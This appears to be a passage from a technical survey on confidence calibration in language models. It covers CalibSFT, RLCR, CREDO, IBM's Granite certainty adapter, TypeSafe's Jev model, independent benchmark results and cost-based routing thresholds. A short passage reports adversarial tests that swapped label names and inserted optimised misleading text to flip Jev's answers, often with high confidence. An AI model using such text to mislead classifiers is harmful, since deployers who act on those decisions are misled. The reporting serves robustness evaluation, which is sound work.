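| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.863 | 45.7% | 0.182 | 0.713 |

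CalibSFT widens the range of confidences the model expresses, and reinforcement learning then improves how well those confidences rank answers. Combining CalibSFT with four other reinforcement-learning methods also lowered their average ECE and raised their average AUROC. RLCR's calibration error on general questions was still about twice its error on mathematics.

### Reading the confidence from two tokens

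Even with a wider starting range, the model's stated confidence still varies randomly because the model samples it as text. If it states 0.6 half the time and 0.8 half the time for an answer with a 70% chance of being right, its average confidence is correct, but the variation adds 0.01 to the expected Brier score. Sampling also limits what the model can learn from the reward, since a low reward for "0.9" doesn't indicate which way to move the number or how far.

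*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents CREDO, which computes confidence from token probabilities instead of having the model sample a number. CREDO adds two tokens to the vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low. After the model writes its answer and an analysis, a program calculates the confidence as the high token's share of the two tokens' combined probability, as in a yes-or-no self-check. This share varies smoothly with the model's weights, so training can reduce its squared error directly, as in ordinary regression. Reinforcement learning still trains the answer and the analysis. CREDO also gives more weight to responses whose grade differs most from the confidence, such as confident mistakes.

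Fan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B three times on mathematics and three times on programming, then tested each version on both.

| Training | Test | Accuracy, RLCR | Accuracy, CREDO | ECE, RLCR | ECE, CREDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 68.2% | 75.2% | 0.159 | 0.103 |
| Programming | Programming | 55.3% | 60.0% | 0.075 | 0.064 |
| Programming | Mathematics | 51.5% | 56.0% | 0.170 | 0.117 |
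| Mathematics | Programming | 50.2% | 50.4% | 0.228 | 0.138 |

CREDO's calibration advantage was clearest when the model was tested on a different subject from the one it was trained on. When it was both trained and tested on programming, the difference in ECE was within the variation between runs. The accuracy gains are less reliable than the calibration gains because they depended on how heavily training weighted the calibration loss. Accuracy on mathematics was 75.3% in one run at the chosen weight of 0.03, compared with 71.5% at 0.01 and 70.8% at 0.05, while ECE stayed between 0.09 and 0.13.

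Replacing the sampled number with a continuous one is not enough to calibrate a model. When Fan and colleagues calculated an average confidence from the RLCR model's digit probabilities, AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.831 to 0.852, but ECE barely changed. Training CREDO's two tokens only through rewards gave an ECE of 0.262, so the direct regression was needed for calibration.

A continuous confidence score also gives a selective-answering system more thresholds to choose from. On mathematics, RLCR's scores allowed 15 thresholds and CREDO's allowed 372. When each model answered the 80% of questions it was most confident about, RLCR got 91.0% of them right and CREDO got 96.2%, though part of that difference comes from CREDO's higher overall accuracy.

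Fan and colleagues also tested a small auxiliary predictor attached to a model trained on correctness alone. The predictor learned from the grades but did not influence the answers. The table compares one run of each method.

| Method | ECE, maths | AUROC, maths | ECE, programming | AUROC, programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.167 | 0.837 | 0.070 | 0.820 |
| Auxiliary predictor | 0.106 | 0.902 | 0.125 | 0.832 |
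| CREDO | 0.094 | 0.933 | 0.052 | 0.869 |

The auxiliary predictor ranked answers better than RLCR in both subjects and was better calibrated on mathematics, so training the answering model to state its confidence is not always the stronger approach. CREDO did best on every measure, but it requires control over the target model's training and access to its token probabilities.

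## Confidence scores in released products: IBM's certainty adapter and TypeSafe's Jev

IBM and TypeSafe AI have released products that provide confidence scores for outside developers to use. IBM publishes an adapter that rates the answers of its open-weight Granite models. TypeSafe sells access to Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text.

### How IBM's adapter produces a score

IBM first released the adapter in 2025 for Granite 3.2 8B Instruct, a chat model with 8 billion parameters. After the model answers a question, a program adds a marker that opens a "certainty" turn, and the adapter writes one of ten levels (5%, 15% and so on up to 95%). The adapter can also give a score before the model answers, so a system can send a hard question elsewhere without first generating an answer.

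*Activated LoRA* (2025) describes how IBM trained the certainty adapter. The researchers collected and graded the base model's answers to a wide range of question-answering datasets. They then gave each question and answer back to the base model with a follow-up prompt, and trained a probe to turn the result into a calibrated score. According to IBM Research's model card, *Granite 3.2 8B Instruct*, the probe follows the Thermometer method, and the adapter learned to reproduce the probe's output.

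The scores tend to cluster in the middle of the scale. If the adapter cannot distinguish an answer that is certainly right from one with a 50% chance of being right, the calibrated score for both is 75%. An 8-billion-parameter model often lacks the knowledge to separate such cases and has to extrapolate from its training questions. Moderate scores are therefore a sign that the adapter has trouble telling answers apart, but they can still be well calibrated. The answer "I don't know" may get a very low score because it is easy to recognise as not being the correct answer, even when it is the appropriate one.

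### IBM's results and warnings

IBM tested the adapter on MMLU, which was not among the 20 training datasets. Average ECE across its subjects was 0.064, compared with 0.20 for the base model. In the worst subject it was 0.10, compared with 0.60. The worst-case improvement matters most to a developer who doesn't know which subjects users will ask about.

Much of the remaining 0.064 may be noise, as with Thermometer's own results on MMLU, because each subject has few questions. The test is also fairly close to the training data, which included other multiple-choice exams in science and medicine. IBM reports no AUROC, so the result does not show how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

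The base model's figures are harder to interpret. IBM reports an average accuracy of 89% on MMLU. Overconfidence can contribute at most 0.11 to the ECE of a model that is right 89% of the time. An average ECE of 0.20 would therefore mean that the base model was also often underconfident, unless the accuracy figure measures something else.

IBM called the release experimental and advised against using it in real deployments. It also warned that the adapter rates only Granite's own answers. Other researchers have shown that one model can rate another's answers, but this adapter was trained on a single model's record, so its scores could be too high or too low for a model with a different record.

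*A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Danilevsky, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) warns that the score can be high even when the retrieved documents do not contain the answer. This is because the score predicts whether the answer is correct, using both the documents and the model's own knowledge. A company that needs every answer to be supported by its documents must check for that separately.

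### The 2026 Granite releases

IBM has since made the adapter part of a standard set. In March 2026, it released three libraries of adapters for Granite 4.0 Micro (*What's New in Mellea 0.4.0 + Granite Libraries Release*). The model card for the *Granite Core Library* now lists certainty adapters for that model and for the 3B, 8B and 30B versions of Granite 4.1. The card describes their scores as calibrated but gives no ECE, so the 0.064 measured on Granite 3.2 may not hold for the newer models.

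IBM also builds the adapter into Granite Switch, which combines a Granite model and 12 adapters in one file. IBM Research's *Building AI more like software* explains that the adapters can reuse the base model's stored computation instead of processing the conversation again, so each score takes little compute. The post calls Granite Switch experimental. The model card, IBM's *Granite Switch 4.1 8B Preview*, recommends the certainty adapter for important decisions but tells deployers to test all the adapters on their own use cases first.

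### What TypeSafe discloses about Jev

Jev, released in September 2026, takes a piece of text or data with one or more questions and returns probabilities rather than text. TypeSafe's *Introduction* lists three types of question. "Choice" picks from a list of options, "Score" places the text on a rubric, and "Noul" gives the probability that a statement is true. A Noul question can serve as a yes-or-no check of another model's answer.

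In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, TypeSafe's founder Diogo Almeida (2026) attributes Jev's probabilities to a training method called Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions. The post contrasts this method with training on human preferences or on answers that a program can verify. The stated aim is "epistemically honest probabilities", but the post does not explain how the training rewards them. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026), a review of 28 early papers, confirms that the architecture, training data and reward are not public. The reward may resemble RLCR's Brier penalty, but outsiders cannot check this.

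TypeSafe's published tests also do not show whether Jev's confidence scores are calibrated. They compare Jev with the average answer of two leading language models, so they measure agreement with those models rather than correctness. The launch post explains "calibrated" as "higher confidence means higher accuracy", which describes how well the scores rank answers rather than whether they match the actual rate of correct answers.

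### Why a fixed set of replies does not prevent errors

Jev can only choose from a list of permitted replies, so it cannot invent text. Almeida's claim that it "can't hallucinate" is true in this narrow sense. But if the permitted replies are "refund", "lost card" and "other", Jev can still wrongly choose "refund" with high confidence, and software that acts on that choice will do the wrong thing.

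In one example from Tang and Zheng's review, Sun and colleagues swapped the names "yes" and "no" but left each option's definition attached to its original meaning. Jev still returned a valid option every time, but its AUROC fell from 0.815 to 0.581. In another, Xu added text that was optimised to mislead the model without changing the right answer. Jev switched to a wrong option in 61.4% of the decisions it had initially got right, and in most of those cases it gave the wrong option a probability of at least 0.7. Neutral text caused a switch in only 2.2%.

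The right answer may also be missing from the list. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) tested this on CLINC150, a set of user requests with 150 possible intents, by adding an option for requests that fit none of them. Jev chose that option for 77.6% of such requests and assigned the rest to intents that did not apply. Without the option, it would have got all of these requests wrong.

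### Verne's test on banking messages

In October 2026, the company Verne published a test of Jev by its data engineer, Samira Islam (2026), titled *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*. The messages came from Banking77, a public dataset in which each message is labelled with one of 77 intents. Jev was right on 79.5% of the messages with an average confidence of 88.1%, and its ECE was 0.086.

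Jev's highest confidence score was reliable. It gave 41% of its answers a confidence of 1.0, and 97.5% of those were right. But only 44% of the answers scored between 0.6 and 0.7 were right. The averages imply that all the answers scored below 1.0 had a mean confidence of about 80% and an accuracy of about 67%.

Islam then fitted a temperature to 50 labelled messages and measured the effect on the others. Over 50 random splits, the median ECE fell by about a third, from 0.092 to 0.059. Using 400 labels lowered it only to 0.058, so the extra labels barely helped. In 6.2% of messages, Jev gave the correct intent a probability of exactly 0. Neither a temperature nor falling back on Jev's second choice can fix these cases.

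Deußer and colleagues, at the University of Bonn and other German institutes, got nearly the same result on the full Banking77 test set of 3,076 messages, with an accuracy of 79.7% and an ECE of 0.087. They note that the 77 intents partly overlap, so some of the apparent overconfidence may come from debatable labels.

### Independent tests on other tasks

Banking77 was one of 37 public datasets in the Bonn test, in which researchers sent Jev 346,009 requests for less than $10. They fixed the wording of each question before the test and gave no solved examples. They put the same questions to Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model, and read its probabilities for the permitted replies.

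| Dataset | Jev's accuracy | Accuracy on its most confident half | Jev's ECE | Qwen's ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele, reading in 122 languages | 86.7% | 98.7% | 0.015 | 0.081 |
| MMLU | 91.8% | 98.1% | 0.025 | 0.045 |
| SIB-200, topics in 205 languages | 81.5% | 98.2% | 0.045 | 0.065 |
| Banking77 | 79.7% | 96.3% | 0.087 | 0.094 |
| ANLI, whether one text implies another | 73.9% | 86.9% | 0.102 | 0.092 |
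| Emotion, feelings in short messages | 58.5% | 73.3% | 0.279 | 0.249 |

Jev's ECE was 0.028 when the researchers pooled all 279,925 answers to Choice questions. Three large datasets supplied 63% of those answers, which makes Jev look better calibrated than it is. Its unweighted average ECE across the 22 Choice datasets was 0.061. Jev was overconfident on 20 of them, and its ECE was usually highest where its accuracy was lowest.

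Jev's yes-or-no probabilities had different errors. On eight datasets with one such question per text, they were slightly too low, averaging 46.5% when the true share of "yes" was 51.8%. When the researchers asked about many labels at once, most of them rare, the probabilities were far too high, averaging 20.9% against a true share of 4.1%. Jev answers each question separately, so when it labels the emotions in a message, it cannot use the fact that usually only one or two of the 28 apply.

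Averaged over the 33 datasets with a Choice or yes-or-no question, Jev's ECE was 0.074 and Qwen's was 0.075. Jev's special training gave it no clear advantage in average calibration over an ordinary language model whose probabilities are available, though Jev was more accurate on most datasets. A smaller open model, Gemma 4 E4B, had a much worse ECE of 0.184.

Jev's results on old public benchmarks may also be too favourable. It did better on MMLU's calculation-heavy subjects than on the others, although TypeSafe lists arithmetic as a weakness and both open models did worse on those subjects. Deußer and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that Jev's training data included MMLU questions. If they are right, Jev's calibration on MMLU is weak evidence of its calibration on a company's private data.

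A correction that suits one task can make another worse. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (Rafe and Das, 2026) compared Jev's probabilities with human labels on police reports of car crashes in Texas. The calibration slope of Jev's probabilities was 1.63, which means they were too close to 50%. By the slope alone, a stated 80% should have been about 91%, and a stated 5% about 0.8%. Correcting this requires a temperature below 1, whereas Verne's messages needed one above 1. Recalibration on human labels reduced the error on held-out crash reports from 0.0231 to 0.0069, but Rafe and Das call its transfer to other data "a hypothesis rather than a finding".

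### Setting a threshold for routing

A product can act on answers above a confidence threshold and send the rest to a person or a stronger model. The right threshold depends on what mistakes and reviews cost. If a review costs $R$, an automatic mistake costs $E$, and the reviewer is always right, then acting on an answer with a chance $p$ of being right is cheaper when

$$(1-p)E < R, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 1 - \frac{R}{E}$$

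If a review costs $2 and a mistake costs $5, skipping the review saves money only when the answer is more than 60% likely to be right. If Jev's score for an answer is 0.65, the expected cost of skipping the review is 0.35 × $5 = $1.75, so the answer would go unreviewed. But if such answers are right only 44% of the time, as in Verne's test, the expected cost is $2.80, and a review would be cheaper.

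The developer therefore needs to measure accuracy on the product's own cases:

1. Grade the model's answers to a sample of real cases.
2. Sort them by confidence and find the lowest threshold above which accuracy meets the target.
3. Check that threshold on graded cases that played no part in choosing it.
4. Repeat the measurement when the model, the questions or the mix of cases changes.

Islam found that 58% to 60% of Verne's messages could skip human review at a target accuracy of 95%. Out of 1,000 messages, about 590 would go through automatically, with about 30 mistakes among them, and a person would read the other 410.

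The 50 labels that were enough to fit a temperature are too few to verify such a target. About 30 would lie above the threshold, and even if all 30 were right, the true accuracy could be as low as 90%. Even with 200 graded answers above the threshold, 190 of them right, the 95% interval for accuracy runs from about 91% to 97%.

Each question may need its own threshold. Deußer and colleagues tuned thresholds on 1,000 labelled examples for eight types of unfair clause in online terms of service. This raised the F1 score, which penalises both missed clauses and false alarms, from 0.50 to 0.75. Tuning did not help with void clauses in German consumer contracts, because Jev's probabilities barely separated void clauses from valid ones. In the crash reports, people had to review only 0.8% of flagged records overall for 90% of the flags to be right, but up to 72% for some individual variables.

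IBM's adapter offers less choice of threshold because it has only ten levels. Its scores also cluster in the middle, so a strict threshold would pass few answers. IBM suggests routing as a possible use but has not published a test of it.

Sending only doubtful cases to a stronger model can save money. Tang and Zheng describe an experiment by Li and colleagues in which Jev judged other models' answers and passed uncertain cases to GPT-6 Astra. The combination scored 92.5 at 57% of the cost of using GPT-6 Astra alone, which scored 93.1. For some fallback models, however, thresholds chosen on one set of cases did not hold on new ones.

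The savings also depend on the two models making different mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch found that, for Jev's most confident errors in grading answers against detailed rubrics, other language models repeated the same wrong verdict 96% of the time. Confident errors may also never reach the second model. In Verne's test, about 13 of the answers that Jev gave its maximum confidence of 1.0 were wrong, and these would pass any threshold.
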